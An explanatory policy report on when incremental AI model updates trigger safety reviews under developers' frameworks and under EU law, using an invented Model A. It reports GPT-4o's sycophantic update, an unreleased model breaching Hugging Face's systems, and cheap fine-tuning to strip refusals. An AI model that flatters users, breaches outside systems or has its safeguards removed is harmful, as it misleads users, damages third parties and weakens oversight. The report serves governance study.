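# When incremental AI releases should be reviewed, and how their added harm is attributed

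## What is an incremental release, and what does a review of one decide?

An incremental release is an AI deployment made by changing an earlier system's weights, tools, safeguards or set of users. Most releases are incremental. According to The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, leading developers released only a handful of new foundation models (large general models on which other products run) in 2024, but updated those models hundreds of times while people and businesses were already relying on them.

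The Future Society, a policy organisation, sorted 143 updates that five developers made between October 2023 and January 2025 into eight types, then worked out which types could add to large-scale risk. It found that 61.1% of the updates belonged to types that could do so, through new features, greater capabilities or wider deployment, while only 4.8% were mainly about safety or security. The 61.1% figure reflects the potential to raise risk and does not measure harm. The same analysis found that benchmark accuracy had risen since the initial releases by an average of 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning.

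A safety assessment made at launch describes the system as it was then. For each later version, the developer and any overseers have to work out how much of that assessment still holds.

### The layers of a deployed system

What users meet under one product name is a stack of parts, and different updates touch different parts.

| Layer | What it is | A common update | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
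| Pretrained weights | The numbers, learned from a very large body of data, that determine how the model turns input into output | More training on newer data; compression to make the model cheaper to run | Yes |
| Post-training | Further training that shapes how the model behaves, for instance how it follows instructions | Fine-tuning on new examples or on human ratings | Yes |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's request | New wording | No |
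| Safeguards | Filters on requests and answers, monitoring, trained refusals | A stricter or looser filter | Only for trained refusals |
| Tools | Search, code execution and other software that the model can call on | Adding web search | Not necessarily |
| User access | Who can reach the system, where and on what terms | A phone app; publication of the weights | No |

The layers are less separate than they look in a table. Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining produced, so no one can remove it as a separate layer. A single update can also change two layers, as when a developer trains a model to use a tool and then connects the tool.

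*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, makes its main distinction between changes to the model and changes to the system around it. Changes to the model include fine-tuning, unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge), pruning (cutting out parts of the network) and quantisation (storing the weights with less numerical precision). Better prompts, tools and new ways of choosing among the model's possible answers can improve the system's performance without changing the weights. Some engineering work changes neither the model nor the system, such as moving a model to different chips while its outputs stay identical, though this may lower the price for users.

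A review has to consider more than a model's weights. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the 2025 code of practice under the EU's AI Act, applies to models, not systems, but its signatories accept that an assessment should consider the foreseeable system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, because these can affect how well the safeguards work.

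Some changes are still further from the weights. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) list changes to purposes, data pipelines, software dependencies, interfaces and arrangements for human oversight. They worry most about expert users who have learned when to trust a system but, after an update, cannot explain why the same input produces a different output. An update can cause this without breaking any rule or requiring a new assessment.

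An invented example illustrates the main cases. A developer reviews Model A in full and launches it. It then trains the model further and releases the result as A.1. Next, it releases A.2, which has the same weights as A.1 but adds tools for browsing the web and running code. A.3 is the same system as A.2, opened to ten times as many users.

How much A.3 has changed depends on the reference version, which is the earlier version it is compared with. If the reference version is the previous release, A.2, only the number of users differs. If it is the last version to get a full review, and only Model A has had one, the difference also includes the extra training and the tools.

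### What a review can decide

A safety review assesses what could go wrong with a release, how likely that is and how bad it would be, then compares the results with limits set beforehand. Under the EU code's full four-step process, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, determines whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

For an incremental release, the developer need not repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. This saves a lot of work, but someone has to judge which parts those are and may get it wrong. The results of a test of how well Model A refuses dangerous requests may still hold for A.1, or the further training may have weakened the refusals. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore advises developers to re-test the affected components after any material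 change to training data, post-training, architecture, tools or release mode, rather than rely on earlier results.

After a review, the developer may release the model as it is, release it with more safeguards, or delay the release. The added safeguards may be technical, such as a tighter filter, or may concern how the model is released. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions gradual release, gated access and hosted access, in which people use a model on the developer's servers without holding a copy. During a delay, the developer adds protections and tests again, and the delay may be indefinite if the risk stays too high.

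The last possibility is withdrawal, which for an incremental release usually means going back to the previous version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. Withdrawal works only where the developer still controls access. A company that serves a model from its own computers can cut it off quickly, but nobody can effectively recall weights that others have downloaded. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses this difference. Reviewers of an open-weight release therefore have to get the decision right before the weights are published.

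Reviewing a release "beforehand" could mean before internal use or before public launch. Developers often use their most advanced systems inside the company first. If the developer of A.2 gives it to its own engineers months before launch, a review timed to the launch comes after the first deployment. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release.

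### Review, acceptance and responsibility

An update to an AI system raises three questions: whether it should be reviewed, whether its added risk is acceptable, and who is responsible for any harm it causes. These questions come up at different times and need different evidence, but discussions of AI updates often fail to separate them.

The decision whether to review the tools in A.2 has to be made before anyone knows much about their effects. The review trigger, the condition that makes a new or updated assessment necessary, can therefore depend only on what is visible early on, such as the kind of change or the result of a quick test. The Future Society would use the kind of change. Expanded capabilities, new features and new platforms would call for a comprehensive assessment, and minor performance improvements for a simplified one or none. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,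 describes the EU code's full process as applying before the release of a new model or "ahead of a significant update", and most of the difficulty is in deciding which updates are significant.

The review of A.2 is meant to find out whether its added risk is acceptable. A developer that skips the review because it believes the tools add very little risk has assumed the conclusion. Under Commitment 4 of the EU code, reproduced in the online collection *AI Act Documents*, developers determine whether the risks are acceptable and, on that basis, decide whether to proceed. Distinguishing the two steps has some use, since a company may have reasons to hold back a release whose risks it finds acceptable.

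Once somebody has been hurt, responsibility depends on what caused the injury and on what each party had a duty to do. Passing a review does not settle who is responsible, because some releases that rightly passed with an acceptable risk will still cause harm. A change that nobody thought worth reviewing may also turn out to be the cause of an injury.

The parties are also often hard to identify. Ziosi and colleagues observe that one company may both build a model and sell services based on it, that customers who fine-tune models become producers themselves, and that there is no standard way to list what a composite system depends on. If a customer had connected its own database to A.2 before the accident, the developer and the customer could each blame the part the other supplied.

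### Absolute risk, marginal risk and baselines

Judging whether added risk is acceptable requires three terms. The first, absolute risk, is the total risk of a given harm from all sources. For example, the absolute risk of online fraud includes the risk from every model, tool and traditional scam technique available to fraudsters.

Marginal risk is how much a release changes risk relative to a stated baseline. If fraudsters were no better off with A.2 than without it, its marginal risk for fraud would be zero, no matter how common fraud was.

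A baseline is the state of the world against which an assessor judges a release's marginal risk. It may be a world without any modern AI, or today's world, including every rival product.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and leave little evidence from which to estimate a total. But the result depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model among the baselines in use. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers did not consistently specify whether they meant a world without modern AI systems or one that already included the riskiest models available.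 A statement that A.2 adds little risk can be true against one baseline and false against another.

Marginal risk can depend on how many people use a model as well as on what it can do. In any single conversation, A.3 behaves exactly as A.2 does, but A.3 has more users. Williams and colleagues note that the risk of accidents, such as a model giving harmful health advice, is likely to grow with the number of users. A.3 could therefore add a good deal of risk compared with keeping A.2 and its smaller user base.

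### When is an altered model a new model?

Pacchiardi and colleagues say there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of the point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. An engineer can report exactly which weights an update changed and by how much, but can't determine from those measurements when A.1 stopped being Model A.

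The AI Act places duties on whoever provides a general-purpose model, so a provider that has met them for one version needs to know whether the next version counts as a new model with its own duties. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring how far the model's behaviour has changed, but they leave the threshold open as a policy question. They concede that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. A new version could therefore match the old one's scores on capability tests and still need a new safety review.

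*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital that uses an AI system to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes the explanations that doctors see. The hospital's engineers make further alterations. Accuracy remains stable. The provider says it is the same system, but many of the clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment, which would be costly. Liability, compliance and insurance cover all depend on who is right.

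According to Ferrario, a system remains the same system as long as it keeps the same function, the same requirements for working properly and the same level of success in meeting them. By that standard, the triage system is probably no longer the one the provider certified, unless the original assessment allowed for such changes. The criterion is useful because it gives the two sides something definite to argue about, but people still have to choose which requirements count and where one level of success ends and the next begins.

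Ferrario also raises a version of the problem that concerns copies of a system rather than changes over time. The provider in the example has licensed its system to twelve institutions. If local engineers have altered some of the copies, a fault found in one hospital may not exist in the other eleven, and an authority that wants to order a correction has to decide which copies count as the same system.

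Which releases of Model A count as new depends on the test. If only the weights matter, A.1 is a new model, and A.2 and A.3 are the same model as A.1. If the test is what the whole system can do, A.2 might count as new, while A.1 might not if the further training made little difference. A.3 wouldn't count as new under either test, because the only change is how many people can use it.

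## Which changes trigger a review under developers' own frameworks?

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, in which they promise to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to protect against the ones they find. Most of the rules in these frameworks specify events after which the company must test again or revise its assessment, without defining when an update becomes a new model.

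Five types of event can trigger a review. The first is that a model's training compute (the computation spent on training it) reaches some multiple of that used for the last version tested. The second is that a fixed period passes, and the third is that a test shows a rise in capability. The fourth is that the developer changes the conditions of deployment, such as who can use the model or what it can connect to. The fifth is that something goes wrong. Compute and elapsed time are the easiest to check, and developers relied on them first.

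### Compute and the calendar

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the training method, so doubling both quadruples it. The policy also required an evaluation every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

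OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, set a lower multiple. It committed OpenAI to testing whenever effective compute had more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough had occurred, and more broadly as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. A dedicated team would also send a monthly risk report to the company's leadership and board. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

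The choice of multiple considerably affects how often developers must test. If effective compute grew 64-fold over several generations of models, OpenAI's rule would require about six rounds of testing, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

With a compute trigger, a company can work out in advance when a review will be due. But many incremental releases use hardly any training compute. In the invented example, A.1's extra training would probably use a small fraction of the compute used to train Model A, and A.2's browsing and coding tools may not require any training. Reviews under the three-month rules would cover both, though possibly months after users had them.

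Neither kind of trigger covers new knowledge about an old model. In an example scenario from OpenAI's 2023 framework, staff discover a much more effective way to prompt a model, recalculate, and forecast that the next model will reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk within six months. They ask for an urgent review, although there has been no release and no deadline has passed.

After a year, Anthropic doubled its evaluation interval to six months in version 2.0 of its policy, published in October 2024. It also admitted that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. Under the new rule, a model needed a full assessment if it had become "notably more capable". That meant either a gain on automated tests in risky domains equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a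 model's abilities. The second criterion used elapsed time as a proxy for improvements that Anthropic had no good way to measure.

OpenAI dropped its compute multiple in April 2025. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that advances in reasoning could now unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and that the company was releasing better models more often. A rule that required review only when compute doubled could miss these new capabilities.

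### Capability thresholds and deployment conditions

Version 2 applies to any new or updated deployment if it has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and no existing Safeguards Report addresses its risks. A Safeguards Report lists the ways a deployment could cause severe harm, the protections against each and the remaining risk. The thresholds, called High and Critical, cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

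Under this rule, an update can make a model more dangerous without triggering a review. Suppose Model A had already reached High in cybersecurity and had a Safeguards Report for that level. If A.1 were better at hacking but had no plausible chance of reaching Critical, the old report might still cover it.

OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally;
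- any agentic system (one that acts through tools with some independence) that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents used only inside the company;
- any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding significant new features, if the change makes the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable";
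- "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

A distilled model is a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one. The last example is the rule most directly about incremental releases, but it is hard to apply without some test results, because OpenAI can't know that an update has gained an unexpected amount until somebody has measured it. The framework requires automated tests for every covered model, but it doesn't specify what testing an update gets before the company decides whether it is covered. Despite the word "unexpectedly", an update with a large gain that OpenAI had predicted could still be covered, because it could meet the general test of a plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

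If a model did not cross the High threshold, a footnote ordinarily exempts OpenAI's distilled, fine-tuned or quantised versions of it from additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. When OpenAI wrote the footnote, it considered even its most advanced models too weak to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so the exemption applied very widely. It now applies to fewer models, because OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level for cybersecurity. The exemption does not apply to a fine-tuned version of Sol, although Sol's Safeguards Report may still cover it.

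OpenAI runs automated tests on each release its framework covers, and sets in advance which scores indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group may conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts or a laboratory study. It also decides whether the framework covers an ambiguous release. The group makes recommendations on deployment, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

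OpenAI applied the highest level of the measured-capability trigger to Astra, which it was preparing for release in the summer of 2026. On August 7, after tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities, and it tightened its controls on the model before it had firm proof. By September 1 it had gathered more evidence, and *Path to Astra* designates Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level.

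### Updating an assessment after launch

A second OpenAI document gives more detailed rules for models already on the market. OpenAI (2026) published it on May 28 to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company records its risk assessment in a Model Report. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for considering the risks acceptable "has been materially undermined". Such grounds could include further post-training that changed the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems that raised the risk, or a serious incident. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it also records the reasonably foreseeable conditions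 under which its justification may no longer hold, and anyone considering a later change can check it against those conditions.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in three cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
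- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code of practice.

The first exception sensibly uses the model in the last updated report as its baseline, so several small changes since then should count together. But the comparison covers only capabilities, so OpenAI would have to catch weaker safeguards or wider use through the separate duty to update when the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. The second exception saves the company from revising a report that will soon be out of date, though customers may keep using the older model after its successor appears.

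Between full assessments, OpenAI may run "lighter-touch" evaluations to find out whether a model needs more safeguards or a new report, for example when it releases an updated model or has any reason to believe that a model's risk profile has changed. These evaluations could help detect an unexpected gain in an incremental update, since a quick test could show whether a fuller one is necessary. However, OpenAI says only that it may run them from time to time, so an outsider could not show that the company broke its commitment by skipping them for a particular update.

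### Periodic reports at Anthropic and judgement at Google DeepMind

Anthropic returned to a regular schedule in February 2026, but for a different purpose. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built around Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from the company's models. Anthropic undertook to publish one every three to six months. A minor update can wait for the next report, but if Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those in the last report, it has to explain publicly how the new model affects the analysis.

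According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the reports also give Anthropic's reasons for continuing development and deployment. If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. An independent third party reviews the report if a model meets a very high capability standard and Anthropic has significantly redacted the text.

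The consequences of a review have also changed. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI points out that under version 3.0, Anthropic can report that risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still proceed. The newer policy gives the public more regular information, but a bad result is less certain to stop a release.

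In April 2026, Anthropic clarified the AI research and development threshold in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and said the edits did not significantly change the policy's substance. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since July 8, still has the main sections on a safety roadmap and Risk Reports.

Google DeepMind replaced its compute multiples with a judgement about each version. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) calls for a risk assessment when Google DeepMind first deploys a new frontier model externally. It calls for another for each later version that has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, until the company retires the model or deploys a more capable one. This rule addresses incremental releases more directly than a compute multiple did, but careful people could disagree about whether an improvement is material.

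### Incidents, and OpenAI's changes in 2026

An incident can reveal an existing risk, so it may call for a new review even if the model hasn't changed. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff investigate the cause, scope and impact of a safety incident, then work on longer-term solutions. A serious incident can also justify updating the Model Report.

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A review timed to public launch would have come too late, because the model was still in testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. It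 also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the paper was published on August 18.

Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training and testing with tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. It extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools once it could not rule out Critical capability. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

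These measures went beyond the published framework. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress on August 18, eleven days after the finding about Astra. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was working on a framework to codify this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls this standard an aspiration for now. OpenAI's later post *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safeguards into stages for research, internal deployment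 and external deployment.

If OpenAI adopts such a rule, the decision to continue a training run will itself trigger a review. That would close a gap in release-based rules, but it would not cover a change such as A.2, in which the developer connects new tools to a model without training it further.

### Which of the example releases would be caught?

The table applies each framework's current rules to the three invented releases, as if their developer had adopted that framework. The entries are interpretations, since the frameworks' developers have not ruled on such cases.

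| Release | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, policy since version 3.0 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.1: more training | Caught if it might reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover, or gains unexpectedly much | Possible light evaluation; new report if a material change undermines the old one | Prompt public analysis if significantly more capable; otherwise the next Risk Report | Caught if performance rises materially |
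| A.2: browsing and code tools | Probably caught, as a significant new feature, if the old reports no longer fit | New report if the tools materially raise the risk | Same as for A.1 | Caught if the tools count as a meaningful new capability |
| A.3: ten times the users | Probably missed, unless the safeguards relied on limited access | New report if wider use materially raises the risk | Next Risk Report | Probably missed |

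A.3 is the hardest to catch because most of the rules are triggered by changes in what a model can do. Under the Preparedness Framework, whether A.3 needs a review depends on why OpenAI thought A.2 was safe. One argument OpenAI allows in a Safeguards Report is that the people with access will not misuse the model. If A.2's report relied on that argument, opening the system to ten times as many people would undermine it, and A.3 would need a review. If the report relied on A.2 refusing dangerous requests, its argument might still hold, even though ten times as many people could now look for ways around the refusals.

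A.1 depends most on which earlier version an update is compared with. A developer that compared each update only with the previous release could find every gain too small to matter. The Preparedness Framework does not specify which earlier version to use when judging whether an incremental update brings an unexpectedly large gain.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, ten days after publishing version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Like A.1, the update came from further training. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, OpenAI wrote that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

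OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together may have made the model more sycophantic, and that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

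OpenAI did review the update. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's safety evaluations focused on direct harm by malicious users, and its checks for severe risks covered dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None of the tests used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the test scores and the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

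OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. It then said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the numerical results were good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, let some users try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

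A stricter capability trigger would probably not have helped. Flattery falls outside the framework's three areas of dangerous capability, and version 2 had just moved persuasion risks to other company policies. The review failed because of what it measured and how OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts. The case also shows the risk of approving the parts of an update one at a time, since a problem may appear only when the developer combines them.

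### Releases without a full report

Even if a company tests a release thoroughly, outsiders can't easily tell whether it followed its own rules unless it publishes the results. This problem led to a dispute over GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released to software developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card, the report in which it usually describes a model's safety tests.

OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get a separate system card. Critics thought the model's improvements were a reason to publish one. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that a more sophisticated model could pose greater risks. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT the following month, Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, replied that the model offered no new ways of interacting with it and was no more intelligent than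 o3, another OpenAI model. He considered the safety considerations substantial but different from those for a frontier model.

The two sides were using different reference versions. GPT-4.1 was a large step up from GPT-4o but not an advance on the most capable model in OpenAI's range. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the problems on a well-known programming benchmark, against 33.2% for GPT-4o. Heidecke's comparison with the most capable model is reasonable for judging whether a new model introduces a dangerous capability that the company's earlier models lacked, but it gives customers switching from GPT-4o no information about how the new model behaves.

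In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published the day after GPT-4.1, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". In the framework itself, it promises disclosure for "major deployments". OpenAI decides which releases fit either description, so it could omit a report for GPT-4.1 without clearly breaking either promise.

Google faced similar criticism over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it made available in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. It published a model card about three weeks after the first release. The public had been using the model in the meantime, so labeling the release "experimental" delayed the report but not people's exposure to any risks the model carried.

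## Which changes trigger a review in law?

Developers can't change legal review triggers the way they can change their own safety frameworks. These triggers also bind companies that have never published a framework, such as a supplier that adapts somebody else's model for hospitals.

The laws differ in what they regulate. The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as Model A, and another for high-risk systems, meaning products with sensitive purposes such as hiring or medical care. California regulates models that took a very large amount of computation to train. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that serves as a medical device. One update may fall under several of these laws and trigger a review under some but not others.

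### Further training by the original developer

Under the EU's rules, a model remains the same model when its own developer updates it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start a model's lifecycle at the "large pre-training run", the main training that builds its general abilities, and include everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after launch. The Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as distillation, quantisation and merging weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

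The law firm Orrick compared the draft with the final text in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). According to Orrick, the final text makes explicit that further development by the original provider never produces a new model, even if it uses a great deal of computation.

A.1 and A.2 therefore count as the same model as Model A, but they are still subject to review. The developer must keep the model's documentation up to date. If the model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's lifecycle. The Commission expects the developer to take some measures continuously and more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

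Further training can also bring a model under the systemic-risk rules for the first time. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, or arithmetic steps). This total is cumulative, so a developer below the threshold has to keep counting. If Model A took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the extra training for A.1 took 2 × 10²⁴, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵. The developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it would.

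The developer may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It can't avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission considers them a way to manage systemic risk, not evidence that there is none. If the Commission accepts the developer's argument, the developer must notify it again after a "substantial change" in the facts behind the decision. An update that greatly improved the model's test scores would presumably qualify.

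The broad definition of a lifecycle may also affect deadlines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines from August 2, 2026, but providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. If an update never creates a new model, updated versions of these older models would seem to have until that date too.

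### Changes made by another company

Different rules apply when a customer or another outside company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses one third as much computation as training the original model did.

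For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the outside company would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to cross the threshold. If it doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or one third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. In this example, the substitute threshold is a sixth of the true one. A developer that keeps its training figures secret could expose some of its customers to duties they would otherwise avoid.

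The Commission made the threshold relative because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, a company that fine-tuned a large model could become a provider while one that trained a small model on the same data would not.

The new provider's duties after crossing the threshold depend on the original model. For most models, they cover only the modification, so the provider must document what it changed, apply a copyright policy to the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If the original model carries systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the new provider must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risk.

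The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

The criterion is easy to apply, but it measures the computation used for a modification rather than the modification's effect. A company could use a tiny fraction of the original computation to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. That would change the model's systemic risk, perhaps by a lot, while staying far below the threshold. The Commission could still treat the company as a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the main test is how significant the change is. But a company that relied on the figure would have a reasonable complaint. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative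 interpretation.

The Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including inexpensive attempts to remove safeguards. The EU's code of practice supports this reading, since it requires safeguards robust enough to withstand fine-tuning attacks.

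It may also be unclear who made a modification. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model by uploading data, while the weights stay on the developers' computers. The Commission says that this depends on the case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, the fine-tuned model remains part of the original model's lifecycle, and the customer does not become a provider, however much computation the fine-tuning used.

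These guidelines set out who has duties under the AI Act, but who must compensate an injured person depends on other laws, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive.

### When the code of practice requires a new assessment

A duty to assess risk continuously does not specify how much a developer must do after each update. The code's safety chapter, which companies may sign as a way to show they comply with the Act, sets two levels of effort.

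The first consists of quick, often automated evaluations. Measure 1.2 of the code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies to define when they will run them. The timing may depend on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the compute available when the model runs, or the tools and other means it can use. Each company must describe and justify its choice. If the results are worrying, it must widen the assessment or carry out a full one.

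The second level is the full assessment. A company must complete one before it first puts a model on the market, and again whenever its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds, the test that OpenAI also uses in its Frontier Governance Framework. Besides OpenAI's examples of further training, new uses and serious incidents, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists:

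- material changes in the model's tendencies or means of acting, for instance through new tools or more computation per answer;
- near misses, and serious incidents that involve a similar model;
- much better ways of testing, or other reasons to think the old assessment is wrong.

A company may therefore have to reassess a model that it has not touched.

If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update to its Model Report, the code requires it to finish the full assessment and the update before releasing the change. If something else calls for the update, such as an incident, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of it.

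A company must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI's three exceptions to this duty come from the code, but the code's version of the first exception also requires that the model's propensities and affordances have not changed. Affordances are features of a model's setting that affect what it can do, including its tools. A model that had become more willing to deceive people, or had gained a web browser, could therefore qualify for OpenAI's version of the first exception but not the code's.

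The code also lists the number of users and the way a company distributes its model as possible sources of systemic risk. A large enough increase in users could amount to a material change in use, even if the model has not changed.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The code has lighter requirements for models that are similar to one already judged safe. A company must first identify a safe reference model. It must know that model well, which the code assumes if the company developed the model itself, and have no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also either have passed a full assessment, with the report received by the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025.

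A second model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- the company does not foresee a materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error;
- the company knows of no difference between the two, for example in design, tools or safeguards, that is likely to increase the risk materially.

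The second condition has some give in it. A company may disregard minor gains in capability if they do not materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies for every risk the company has identified does not need the six-monthly update. The company also does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report or, for the risks in question, give outside evaluators free access to the model after launch. It still has to identify the risks and explain to the AI Office why the comparison is justified.

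Models from before July 2025 can serve as references even if nobody assessed them under the code, but a new model benefits only if it scores about as low as the old one. The third condition is important for changes like A.2. On benchmarks that test a model without tools, A.1 and A.2 would score the same, but a browser and the ability to run code are known differences that could increase the risk of cyberattacks.

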